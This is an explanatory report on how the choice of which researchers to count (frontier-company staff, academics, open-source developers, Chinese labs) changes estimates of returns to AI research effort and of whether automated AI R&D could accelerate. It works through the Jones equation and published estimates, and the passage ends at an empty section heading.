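# Which researchers count as contributing to frontier algorithmic progress

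## What is the research input behind AI efficiency gains, and why does it matter who is in it?

Algorithmic progress is improvement in AI methods and data that lets a system reach the same performance with less computing power ("compute"). It is one of the two main sources of progress in AI. The other is using more compute, by buying more or better chips. Algorithmic progress comes from research, and the amount of research behind a given gain depends on whose work one counts.

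In image recognition, for example, OpenAI tracked how much compute it took to train a system to a fixed level of performance. That amount fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, as Eth and Davidson (2025) report in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, so efficiency doubled about every 16 months. The figure counts the calculations in a training run rather than their price, so it excludes improvements in chips over those years.

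In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on 32 specialised chips for a week, at a cost of about $43,000. In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in a note reproduced on Willison's blog (2026) that he could now beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests after three hours of training, for about $73. That is a 600-fold saving, though part of it comes from better chips. Karpathy added that many of his latest improvements originated in modded-nanogpt, an open-source project whose code anyone can read and change. The project's contributors clearly produced some of the algorithmic progress for models of GPT-2's level. Whether they also contributed to progress in the best models of 2026 depends on whether their ideas reach the companies that build those models.

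Those models make up the frontier, the most capable AI models at a given date. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models on one capability scale and defined the frontier as the models that advanced the state of the art when they were released. On that scale, the frontier rose about 0.55 units a year. In late 2025 the ten best models, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI among others, were within about 0.2 units of each other, or roughly four months of progress. Frontier companies are the firms that build such models. There are few of them because of the cost, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts at hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading system developed from scratch.

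Research input is the amount of research effort, per year or in total, that an analyst credits for AI efficiency gains. Analysts can't observe it directly, so they use stand-ins such as the number of researchers, the number of people publishing papers, or spending.

### The Jones equation

Economists already had an equation linking research to efficiency. Charles Jones proposed it in 1995 for the productivity of a whole economy, and later authors applied it to computer chips, crops and medicines. The version for AI software, as set out in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, reads:

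growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · E^λ

- A is efficiency. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define it as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. If the compute needed falls 44-fold, A rises 44-fold.
- E is the research input at a given moment.
- λ (lambda) governs what happens when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice the researchers produce twice the growth rate. If λ is 0.5 they produce only about 1.4 times as much, because they duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results.
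- β (beta) governs how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. If β is 1, then once efficiency has doubled, the same team achieves only half the growth rate it did before. If β is 0, ideas never get harder to find.
- θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall speed. It drops out of what follows.

λ and β are hard to estimate separately, but their ratio is easier. Suppose that efficiency grows at a steady rate g_A while research input grows at a steady rate g_E. Taking logarithms of both sides of the equation gives:

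ln(g_A) = ln(θ) − β · ln(A) + λ · ln(E)

Now let time pass. The left side stays put, because g_A is constant. On the right, ln(A) rises by g_A a year and ln(E) by g_E a year, and the two movements have to cancel:

0 = −β · g_A + λ · g_E

Rearranging gives the formula on which most of the argument about AI research turns:

r = λ / β = g_A / g_E

The returns to research effort, r, is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input. Two growth rates are enough to estimate it.

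Both growth rates must be in log units, meaning the natural logarithm of the factor by which something grows in a year. A doubling is 0.69 and a tripling is 1.1. If efficiency triples each year while research input doubles, r is 1.1 divided by 0.69, or about 1.6, because a tripling amounts to about 1.6 doublings. Percentages would wrongly give 200% divided by 100%, or 2.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call this division of growth rates the "naive" method. They consider it adequate for rough estimates but warn that it can mislead when growth is uneven and λ is small. Cunningham and colleagues think past growth in AI efficiency has been smooth enough to make the method a reasonable benchmark, though they would not expect it to hold if AI began to speed up its own development.

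Eth and Davidson define r slightly differently, as the number of times software doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far. Under steady exponential growth this makes no difference, since the running total grows at the same rate as the yearly amount. In a young field whose workforce has grown in bursts, the two definitions can give different values.

### The threshold at r = 1

The interest in r comes mostly from one scenario. Suppose AI systems take over all the research that improves AI, running on a fixed stock of chips. Research input is then no longer a number of people. It is the stock of compute, c, multiplied by how efficiently AI systems use it, so E = c · A. Putting that into the Jones equation gives:

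growth rate of A = θ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

The sign of λ − β determines whether progress speeds up or fades. If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and each gain in efficiency raises the growth rate. If r is below 1, each gain lowers the growth rate. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant.

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen. Two researchers need three months for the six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months for the eighteen. Progress slows because the work triples each time while the workforce only doubles. If instead each doubling takes one and a half times as many papers as the last, the second doubling takes a month and a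 half, the third takes a little over a month, and within the model efficiency becomes infinite after a total of eight months. The slowing case corresponds to an r of about 0.6 and the accelerating one to about 1.7.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that r must eventually drop below 1 as progress runs into computational and physical limits, and that nobody knows how far away those limits are. Software gains can still be large when r is below 1. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.7 and efficiency takes a month to double at first. Each doubling takes about 35% longer than the one before, but software still improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year.

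The step from A to a bigger research workforce is also open to some doubt. It is straightforward if A measures the cost of running an AI system, because halving that cost lets twice as many automated researchers run on the same chips. But most data on AI concern the cost of training, and cheaper training yields more capable systems rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues have to assume that the effective number of researchers grows in proportion to the gain in capability in order to treat the two as equivalent. They call this assumption "potentially questionable".

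Published estimates of r for software fall on both sides of 1, and many are so close to 1 that a moderate change in either growth rate would move them to the other side.

### What the equation leaves out

AI research involves running experiments as well as thinking, and experiments take a great deal of compute. The simple form includes only the thinking. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research compute went into experiments and other training that did not feed directly into a released model, and the rest into final training runs.

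This matters for r because staff and compute grew together. An analyst who puts only people into E will credit them with gains that partly came from more chips for experiments, and Chan and colleagues conclude that this biases estimates of r upward for a world in which compute stops growing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) raises the possibility that much of the measured gain in efficiency comes from scaling up rather than from a steady supply of new inventions, because some methods save far more compute in large models than in small ones, and the compute used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year.

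One reply is that more efficient software also reduces the compute experiments need, and another is that small experiments can sometimes stand in for large ones. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. It is unclear whether this works for most of the questions researchers care about. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not set off runaway progress if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and it is not known whether they do.

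Cunningham and colleagues would fix the equation by defining research input as an average of the growth of human researchers, experiment compute, and the compute that runs AI systems as researchers. Each would be weighted by its share of spending, but those shares are mostly unknown outside the companies. Even with perfect data on chips, we would still have to decide whose researchers and whose experiments to include in the average.

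### Why the boundary moves the answer

The formula for r has two parts, and the choice of whom to count affects only one of them:

g_A comes from one measurement of efficiency, and it is the same whoever gets the credit.
g_E is the growth rate of whichever group the analyst has decided to count.

Whom the analyst counts can reverse the forecast. Suppose, using invented numbers, that efficiency triples each year. If the analyst counts a small group of researchers that quadruples each year, r is ln 3 / ln 4, or about 0.8, and automated research would fade. If the analyst instead counts a much larger group that grows by half each year, r is ln 3 / ln 1.5, or about 2.7, and automated research would accelerate.

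Counting more people can make research look more productive because the formula for r depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, not on how many there are. Erdil and colleagues give the example of computer chess, where one could count the people working on the leading chess programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. They observe that in a new field the narrow count often grows far faster, because it starts from a lower base. Chan and colleagues note that r comes out the same if the researchers left out grow in number at the same rate as those counted.

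The problem is older than AI. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, applied this kind of analysis to several industries. They wanted to include the falling price of light but gave up. Electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed, and they did not know how to build a research input series that captured all the relevant work.

Erdil and colleagues doubt that fitting each candidate for E to the record of efficiency can show which is best. They report that in practice, often no measure of research input fits significantly better than the assumption that research effort has no effect at all. So the choice of whom to count in E has to rest on other evidence, above all on whose ideas end up in frontier models.

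### The candidates

Five groups have some claim to a place in the research input for frontier AI:

- Research staff at frontier companies. Everyone counts them. They number in the thousands, by Chan and colleagues' description.
- Academics, who work at universities and public institutes and mostly publish what they find.
- Open-source developers, such as the contributors to modded-nanogpt.
- Chinese laboratories, among them DeepSeek and the group at Alibaba that builds the Qwen models.
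- Other industry: companies outside China that do AI research without building frontier models, including smaller developers such as Mistral in France.

A narrow definition of research input counts only the research staff at frontier companies. A broad definition adds others whose ideas may reach those companies, such as academics, open-source developers and Chinese laboratories. These groups can overlap, since a professor may write open-source code and a Chinese laboratory may release its models for anyone to use. The broad definition counts far more people. Eth and Davidson guess that perhaps hundreds of thousands of people worldwide do research on AI software of some kind, and think the vast majority are not working on improving the most capable systems.

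That last point does not settle whether to leave them out, because research can have spillovers, which are benefits to organisations that did not pay for it. If a frontier company reads an academic's paper and trains its next model more cheaply as a result, the academic has contributed to frontier progress without working on a frontier model.

Nor does an analyst have to choose between counting outsiders fully and ignoring them. The spillover weight, w, expresses how much one unit of outside research adds to frontier progress, relative to one unit inside a frontier company:

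E = (research inside frontier companies) + w · (research outside)

A w of 0 gives the narrow definition, and a w of 1 counts every outside researcher the same as an inside one. Even a small w can matter, because there are so many outsiders. With 5,000 researchers inside and 200,000 outside, about the order of magnitude of the figures above, a w of 0.025 makes the outsiders' total contribution equal to the insiders', so the two groups' growth rates count equally in g_E. The weight can also differ between groups, since a laboratory that publishes its training methods in detail may pass on far more per researcher than a company that publishes nothing.

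## Whom have published estimates counted?

For the main estimates of r, analysts have counted one group, such as the authors in a database of papers or the staff of one company, and ignored everyone else rather than giving them partial weight. They often chose the group because data on it existed, and they are fairly open about that. Their estimates range from about 0.8 to about 4.

### Authors of papers in four fields

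Erdil and colleagues counted people who publish. They used OpenAlex, an open database that tags scholarly papers by subject, and counted the unique authors of papers with the relevant tags in four fields:

- Computer vision, meaning programs that recognise what is in an image. A paper had to carry the tag for deep learning as well. Efficiency doubled every 9 months between 2012 and 2022.
- Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Here efficiency means how little practice the system needs, and it doubled every 11 months between 2015 and 2019.
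- SAT solvers, which work out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. Efficiency doubled every two years between 1997 and 2018.
- Linear programming, a method for finding the best plan within fixed limits, such as a budget. Efficiency doubled about every six years between 1998 and 2018.

For each field they had only one number for output, the average growth rate of efficiency over the whole period, which is too little to fit a curve. So they started from a wide spread of possible values for r, with 90% of the probability between about 0.03 and 37, and worked out which values were compatible with that growth rate and the growth in the number of authors.

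This narrowed the range considerably. The median is 1.4 for computer vision, with a 90% interval from 0.8 to 2.4. It is 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 1.1 for linear programming, and both intervals extend well below 1. The median for SAT solvers is 3.5, and theirs is the only interval that lies entirely above 1.

SAT solvers improved much more slowly than computer vision, but their r is more than twice as high because few people joined the field. The growth rates imply that the number of authors on SAT solving rose by roughly 9% a year, compared with about 90% in computer vision. A high r can therefore mean either that a small, stable community was very productive or that much of the useful work came from people outside the tag, and the author count is not enough to tell which.

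Erdil and colleagues offer only a limited defense of their choice of input measure. They accept that the results are sensitive to it and say that the data are too scarce to compare input measures. They write that the exercise still demonstrates the method even if the inputs turn out to be poor.

The output data are not ideal for the threshold at r = 1 either, because the threshold concerns the efficiency of running AI systems. The computer vision figure is about training them, and the reinforcement learning figure is about practice, as Epoch AI points out in its summary of the work.

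### Tests of a chess engine

Computer chess offers much better data. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, test proposed changes on a shared platform called Fishtest. Erdil and colleagues used the number of tests completed per day as the research input and gains in Elo, the standard chess rating, as the output. They converted the Elo gains into reductions in computing time, counting about 99 points as a doubling of efficiency. This gave them 255 measurements of efficiency over roughly a decade, along with daily data on tests.

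With that much data they could fit the Jones equation itself. They estimated λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, so r is about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. That is below the threshold of 1, but not by enough to rule out a value above it.

They also tried a shortcut, dividing the annual growth rate of efficiency (55%) by that of tests (23%). This gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. The shortcut is inaccurate when λ is small, as it is here, which is a reason for caution about every estimate that relies on it alone, including the one for OpenAI below.

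Epoch AI gives the chess result more weight than the four fields because the data are better. The chess data also clearly link testing to progress. If testing had no effect, a fit this good would turn up only about 0.4% of the time. When Erdil and colleagues ran the same check on productivity and researcher numbers across the US economy, the figure was 13%, too high to exclude chance. Even for chess, they warn that cause and effect could run the other way, since people may put more work into a project when it looks promising.

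The Stockfish data are good but very narrow. They count tests, which are experiments rather than researchers, so this input is closer to compute than to staff. They also cover only one project, which is the chess equivalent of counting a single frontier company and nobody else. Stockfish's largest jump in efficiency came in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to judge positions. Research on neural networks outside the project must have contributed to that jump, but the count of tests includes none of it.

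### From AI researchers to all of computer science

Eth and Davidson, writing for the research group Forethought, compare efficiency growth in several areas of AI and computer science with growth in the number of human researchers in the field. They conclude that efficiency has probably grown faster, so r is probably above 1.

They give most weight to language models, because they expect automated researchers to be built on them. They estimate that the efficiency of these models doubles about every six months, which is midway between two other figures. Training efficiency doubled about every eight months, but this leaves out improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as fine-tuning. The cost of running a model halved about every four months, but part of that drop came from cheaper chips and lower profit margins.

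If Eth and Davidson are right that efficiency doubles every six months, it quadruples every year. In that case, r is above 1 for any group of researchers that grows less than fourfold a year, and no group discussed here grows that fast. The choice of whom to count therefore affects how far r is above 1, but not whether it is. If efficiency grows more slowly, that choice can again determine whether r is above 1.

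Their broadest estimate takes research input from jobs and degrees in computer science. Efficiency grew about 28% a year and input about 7%, so Eth and Davidson arrive at an r of about 4. (In log units it is closer to 3.6.)

This number is hard to interpret because most people with a computer science job maintain websites, databases or business software, and never try to invent a better algorithm. The profession is also old and large, so it grows slowly, and slow growth in the input makes r so high. If the gains came from a small part of the profession, and that part grew by 28% a year, r would be 1. The estimate does show how much widening the count alone can raise r.

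Some forecasts of very rapid AI progress use estimates of this kind. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), which extends Eth and Davidson's argument, estimates a roughly 60% chance of such an explosion compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one.

### Papers on language models

Anson Ho, who co-wrote the 2024 survey, and the economist Parker Whitfill estimate r for language models directly in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), using two different research inputs.

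One of these is the number of papers. They took papers from OpenAlex tagged as both natural language processing and deep learning, and applied the same statistical method as the 2024 survey. They counted papers instead of authors because some researchers produce more than others.

Ho and Whitfill estimated r in the same way for computer vision and reinforcement learning, and it was highest for language models. The central estimate for language models and its whole 90% interval are above 1. Ho and Whitfill remark that dividing all their central estimates by three would bring each below 1, so the central estimate for language models must be below 3.

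This favours runaway progress if papers are a good proxy for research effort, but Ho and Whitfill think they are a poor one, for several reasons.

A count of language papers misses ideas from the rest of AI. For example, language models commonly use residual connections, which let a signal skip layers of a neural network, and that technique owes much to work in computer vision. Adding all computer vision papers to the count would include many that have nothing to do with language models.

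The count also misses people who train models but don't publish. Although the definition is broad enough to include outsiders, it therefore leaves out a good part of the frontier companies' own staff. An unpublished improvement that saves a frontier company half its training compute adds nothing to the count, while a student's minor paper adds one unit.

λ should be below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work, but in the 2024 survey the median was above 1 in all four fields. For computer vision it was 1.4, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers made progress about 2.7 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and attribute them to thin data. They hope that the ratio of λ to β is still usable even if neither number is reliable alone. They may be right, but λ made a threefold difference to r in the Stockfish case, which is a reason for doubt.

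### OpenAI's staff and compute

Their other research input comes from inside a single frontier company. Ho and Whitfill use data on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025, and they include compute as well as people. Four numbers go into the calculation, with growth rates in log units:

- OpenAI's staff grew by 0.85 a year, a factor of about 2.3.
- Its yearly spending on compute grew by 1.3, a factor of about 3.7.
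- The efficiency of training language models grew by 1.1, a factor of about three.
- The elasticity of research input with respect to compute is 0.67. In other words, 1% more compute adds 0.67% to research input, and 1% more staff adds the remaining 0.33%.

Nobody has measured the elasticity, so Ho and Whitfill infer it from OpenAI's budget. They make the textbook assumption that in a competitive market, each input's share of spending reflects its contribution. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, which makes compute's share 59%. Compute's share rises to about 75% when they count only research staff and include stock pay and a broader set of research spending, and they use the average of the two estimates.

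Research input then grows at the weighted average of the two rates:

g_E = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

r = g_A / g_E = 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96

This is just under the threshold. If OpenAI's staff had doubled each year instead of growing 2.3-fold, r would be 1.00. Raising compute's share from 59% to 75% lowers r from 0.99 to 0.93. Uncertainty about efficiency matters much more. Eth and Davidson cite an estimate that training efficiency for language models doubled every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval from 5 to 14 months. Across that interval, OpenAI's r would fall from about 1.4 to about 0.5.

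The labour figure comes from OpenAI's staff count, and a company that has just launched a hugely popular product hires many people who do no research. If research staff grew by only 50% a year, r would be about 1.1. The calculation covers only one company, but it doesn't separate that company's researchers from its other staff.

Ho and Whitfill think this approach is better than counting papers in one respect, because it tries to measure the people and chips that do the work. They acknowledge that it requires them to assume efficiency has grown at a constant rate, and they think the evidence for that is weak. It also leaves out everyone who works elsewhere, although they write that OpenAI's work is often inspired by academic research.

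### How much of the gap comes from the boundary?

The drop in r from well above 1 to just below it can't be attributed to the narrower definition of researchers alone, because Ho and Whitfill changed two things between the calculations. They switched from the people who publish papers to the staff of OpenAI, and they also added compute.

One can undo the second change by leaving compute out:

r = 1.1 / 0.85 ≈ 1.3

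With staff alone, even the narrow definition gives an r above 1. Adding compute lowers it from 1.3 to 0.96 because OpenAI's compute grew faster than its staff, not because of whom one counts. Chan and colleagues warned of this upward bias, which is about a third here. Their warning also applies to the author counts in the 2024 survey, none of which includes compute.

The boundary could explain at most the gap between 1.3 and the paper-based figure. If the paper-based r were 2, for instance, papers would have to be growing by about 73% a year, compared with 134% for OpenAI's staff. The comparison is also imperfect because the two figures come from different methods. The paper-based figure comes from the method that the 2024 survey used for its four fields, and the OpenAI figure comes from simple division. In those fields, simple division gave an r between 1% and 40% higher than the survey's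 method did on identical data.

A fair test of the boundary would keep compute as an input and add outside researchers along with their compute. Ho and Whitfill can't do this because they don't know how much compute academics have had over time. But they think staff and compute have probably grown more slowly at universities than at companies like OpenAI, because private companies own a growing share of the world's large clusters of AI chips and academics have built a shrinking share of notable AI models. If so, adding academics would lower the growth of research input and raise r.

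It would not take much. Research input has to grow more slowly than 1.1 for r to exceed 1, and OpenAI's grew at 1.15. Suppose that outside research grew by 65% a year, or 0.5 in log units, and accounted for a tenth of the total research input. Then:

g_E ≈ 0.9 × 1.15 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 1.09

r ≈ 1.1 / 1.09 ≈ 1.01

The 65% figure is invented, but the point holds for any group that grows clearly more slowly than OpenAI. The answer to the threshold question depends on whether an analyst thinks outsiders contribute a tenth of the effective research or none of it.

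Ho and Whitfill also give the best reason for counting researchers outside the major companies as contributing little or nothing. These researchers' ideas may be much less useful because it is unclear whether they work at the scale of frontier models. Ho and Whitfill don't pursue the point, but they suggest that further work check whether software progress comes mostly from laboratories with a lot of compute, or from the same few researchers again and again. Either finding would help settle which researchers to count.

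### Counting heads or counting ability

Estimates also depend on how they weight the people inside the boundary. Ho and Whitfill weight all staff equally, so a company that doubles its headcount doubles its labour in their estimate. But a fast-growing company may have to lower its hiring standards, and new staff take time to become useful.

Suppose that an analyst counts everyone who works on language models at the companies. Their number triples each year, but the analyst thinks that average ability is falling, and treats the growth as a doubling. People also get in each other's way, so the analyst marks the doubling down further, to a factor of 1.6. Compute quadruples each year. For its weight the analyst uses 0.4, on the guess that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work about 2.5 times more slowly. Efficiency grows 3.5-fold. Then:

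g_E = 0.4 × ln 4 + 0.6 × ln 1.6 ≈ 0.84

r = ln 3.5 / 0.84 ≈ 1.5

All these inputs are guesses, though none is outlandish. The resulting r is far above 0.96, even though the analyst counted only people inside the companies. Using the raw growth of OpenAI's staff instead of the factor of 1.6 would lower r to about 1.2. Giving compute a weight of 0.67 instead of 0.4 would lower it by about the same amount.

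Part of the markdown is questionable. Automated researchers would also get in each other's way, so it is inconsistent to discount humans for this and then compare the result with a threshold that assumes no such discount for machines. Without that discount, r is about 1.3. The discount for ability is easier to defend, and it matters for outsiders too. If a frontier company's newest recruit counts for less than its best researcher, there is no obvious reason to count every author of a language-model paper as one unit.

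### How far can one trust the company-based figures?

Ho and Whitfill's calculation for OpenAI is close to the weighted average that Cunningham and colleagues recommend, but it leaves out the compute used to run AI systems as researchers. That omission mattered little in 2022 but becomes harder to justify as AI systems take over more of the research.

The weights are also uncertain. A fixed elasticity of 0.67 implies that a company can always make up for missing compute with enough extra staff. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They found that staff could readily replace compute in one version of their model, but hardly at all in another that accounted for the growing size of frontier models. For automated research, how easily staff can replace compute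 could matter more than which researchers are counted.

Their data also show that the narrow definition is unsettled. Whitfill and Wu treat DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, as one of four leading developers, while Ho and Whitfill count research input from OpenAI alone. Both are reasonable uses of limited data. But Ho and Whitfill divide efficiency gains across language models generally by OpenAI's growth, and OpenAI did not produce all of those gains.

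The table gives the estimates together. Ranges in brackets are 90% intervals.

| Source | What it covers | Research input | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision, 2012–2022 | Unique authors | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | Unique authors | 1.6 (0.5 to 3.7) |
| Erdil and colleagues | SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | Unique authors | 3.5 (1.3 to 6.9) |
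| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming, 1998–2018 | Unique authors | 1.1 (0.2 to 3.1) |
| Erdil and colleagues | Stockfish chess engine | Tests run per day | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) |
| Eth and Davidson | Computer science | Jobs and degrees | About 4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Published papers | Between 1 and 3 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, 2022–2025 | OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.96 |
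| Same data, compute left out | Language models, 2022–2025 | OpenAI's staff | 1.3 |

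## How much does the measured growth of research change with the definition?

Measured AI research grows by between 7% and 200% a year, depending on which researchers the count includes. If the training efficiency of language models triples each year (1.1 in log units), as Ho and Whitfill assume, r is about 16 at the slowest growth rate and about 1 at the fastest. Much of the spread comes from adding academics to company staff, but the choice of company also makes a surprising difference.

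### Frontier companies

Frontier companies report their staff numbers only sporadically, so analysts estimate growth rates from press reports, company statements and market research. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* used such sources in about September 2025 to estimate OpenAI's staff at about 7,400 and doubling each year, Anthropic's at 2,300 and growing 2.4-fold, and Google DeepMind's at 6,700 and growing 1.4-fold.

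In log units these rates are 0.69, 0.88 and 0.34, which give an r of 1.6, 1.3 and 3.3. All three companies belong in the narrow definition, yet using DeepMind's staff gives an r more than twice as high as using Anthropic's. On these figures DeepMind added more people in a year than Anthropic, about 1,900 compared with about 1,300, but its growth rate was lower because it started from a much larger base. Weighted by size, the three companies together grew at about 0.57 a year, for an r of 1.9.

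Cunningham and colleagues use a faster growth rate. They take a range of two- to threefold a year for total staff at frontier companies between 2023 and 2025 from Epoch AI's *AI companies*, a database of company disclosures and press reports. They cite a similar range from Whitfill and Wu for OpenAI and Anthropic between 2022 and 2024. Their calibration uses a tripling of both staff and compute, so r is exactly 1. A doubling would have given 1.6 on staff alone.

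The numbers for a single company are uncertain too. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* gets 1.7-fold growth for OpenAI and threefold growth for Anthropic when it uses Epoch AI's staff counts instead of market research. Some sources give only the year of a headcount, and shifting the assumed date can change a growth rate by 0.4, for example from 2.0-fold to 2.4-fold. A change of that size alone would move OpenAI's r from 1.6 to 1.3.

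OpenAI's headcount of 7,400 was probably much too high. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, put it at about 4,500 in March 2026, with plans for 8,000 by the end of the year. The Information had reported 770 in late 2023. Those two press figures imply growth of about 0.77 a year, which is not far from the 0.69 that *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* found with the higher headcounts. The large error in headcount therefore has little effect on the growth rate or on r.

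The counts are also not directly comparable between companies, because Epoch AI includes everyone at OpenAI but only the main AI division at Google, where many support staff work in other parts of the company. Reorganisations can distort growth too. When Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group, DeepMind could gain staff without anyone new taking up research.

Sales hiring probably makes research teams appear to grow faster than they do. Epoch AI found that over about a year, sales and related jobs rose from 18% to 28% of vacancies at OpenAI and from 17% to 31% at Anthropic. If OpenAI's whole workforce had shifted as its vacancies did, the growth rate of the rest of the staff would have been 0.13 lower than that of the total. Subtracting 0.13 from Ho and Whitfill's growth rate of 0.85 would raise r from 1.3 to 1.5. The true correction is probably smaller, because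 a company's workforce changes more slowly than its vacancies.

Including compute can put two frontier companies on opposite sides of the threshold at r = 1. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that compute spending grows fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. With Ho and Whitfill's weight of 0.67 on compute, and staff growth from *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*:

Anthropic: g_E = 0.67 × 1.39 + 0.33 × 0.88 ≈ 1.22, so r ≈ 0.9

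OpenAI: g_E = 0.67 × 1.10 + 0.33 × 0.69 ≈ 0.96, so r ≈ 1.1

Some of that spending pays for serving customers rather than research, so neither figure is precise. The weight on compute also depends on the boundary. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, also infer the weight from how organisations divide their money between staff and everything else, but they use research and development organisations across the United States and get 0.20. With that weight, r would be above 1 for both companies, at about 1.1 and 1.4.

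### Other companies

Industry AI research as a whole is harder to measure, and counting papers would make it look marginal. Poleg's *Share of AI Papers with Corporate Authors* finds company researchers on only a small minority of AI papers up to 2025. Yet companies built 87 of the notable AI models of 2025 and universities built one, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

A few headcounts suggest that some smaller AI companies have grown about as fast as OpenAI. The Information reported that during 2023 the language-model developer Cohere grew from 150 staff to 275, and Synthesia, which makes video-generation software, grew from 139 to 300. These are increases of 0.61 and 0.77 in log units. Both companies had raised a lot of money and served as examples of rapid hiring, so the industry as a whole probably grew more slowly. Still, widening the count from frontier companies to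 AI start-ups might change r very little.

### Authors and papers

Academic research has grown much more slowly than the staff of OpenAI or Anthropic. *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences* (Jurgens, 2026) covers about 142,000 papers from 23 conferences and journals. The main conferences on language processing published about 975 papers in 2015 and over 8,700 in 2025, a growth rate of 0.22 a year. Language papers at general machine-learning conferences grew about twentyfold over the same decade, or 0.30 a year.

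Some of that difference comes from researchers changing where they publish. Established language researchers published about 4% of their papers at general machine-learning conferences in 2015 and 31% in 2025. The 2020 paper introducing GPT-3, for example, appeared at one of these conferences. An analyst who counted only the language conferences would understate how fast language research grew and overstate r.

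Papers are not people, of course. To get from one to the other, one needs to know how many authors a paper has and how many papers an author writes. In log units:

growth of authors = growth of papers + growth of authors per paper − growth of papers per author

*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) reports that the average paper at the main language conference had 3.17 authors in 2015 and 4.94 in 2024. That adds about 0.05 a year to the estimated growth rate of researchers. Papers per author are harder to measure for this field, but *Author Growth Outstrips Publication Growth in Computer Science* (2019) reports that they rose only 0.7% a year across computer science between 1990 and 2012. If language researchers were similar, their number grew at about 0.26 a year rather than 0.22, which lowers r from 5.0 to 4.2. The correction would be smaller if papers per author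 rose faster during the AI boom.

Counts of all AI authors are older and less reliable. *Predicting Star Scientists in the Field of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found 194 authors in 2000 and nearly 54,000 in 2019, or growth of 0.30 a year. But its dataset has only 91 papers for 2000, which must be a small fraction of the field, and starting so low can inflate the growth rate. The count also stops before the recent boom.

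The rates are lower still for broader populations. The number of people publishing in computer science grew 10.6% a year over roughly two decades to 2012. Douglas and Verstyuk find that AI papers and patents have doubled about every ten years over the long run, or about 7% a year. They define research labour very broadly, as everyone in occupations relevant to AI research.

The table applies the same efficiency growth of 1.1 to each population.

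| Who or what is counted | Period | Growth per year | Log units | r | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, all staff | To 2025 | 2.4 to 3× | 0.88 to 1.10 | 1.3 to 1.0 | *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* |
| OpenAI, all staff | 2022–2025 | 2.3× | 0.85 | 1.3 | Ho and Whitfill |
| OpenAI, all staff | Late 2023 to March 2026 | 2.2× | 0.77 | 1.4 | The Information, Fortune |
| Google DeepMind, all staff | To 2025 | 1.4× | 0.34 | 3.3 | *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* |
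| Frontier companies, all staff | 2023–2025 | 2 to 3× | 0.69 to 1.10 | 1.6 to 1.0 | Cunningham and colleagues |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind combined | To 2025 | 1.8× | 0.57 | 1.9 | Calculated from *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* |
| Cohere and Synthesia, all staff | 2023 | 1.8 to 2.2× | 0.61 to 0.77 | 1.8 to 1.4 | The Information |
| Language papers at general machine-learning conferences | 2015–2025 | 1.35× | 0.30 | 3.7 | Jurgens |
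| Papers at language conferences | 2015–2025 | 1.24× | 0.22 | 5.0 | Jurgens |
| AI authors | 2000–2019 | 1.34× | 0.30 | 3.7 | *Predicting Star Scientists in the Field of Artificial Intelligence* |
| Computer science authors | Two decades to about 2012 | 1.11× | 0.10 | 11 | *Author Growth Outstrips Publication Growth in Computer Science* |
| AI papers and patents | Several decades | 1.07× | 0.07 | 16 | Douglas and Verstyuk |

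The last few rows combine recent efficiency gains with growth rates from earlier decades, so they illustrate the arithmetic but aren't usable estimates. An r of 16 would mean that doubling the world's AI research makes software about 65,000 times as efficient, which is not credible. The count has the same flaw as Eth and Davidson's figure for all of computer science, because most of the people in it probably contribute little to language models.

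### Combining insiders and outsiders

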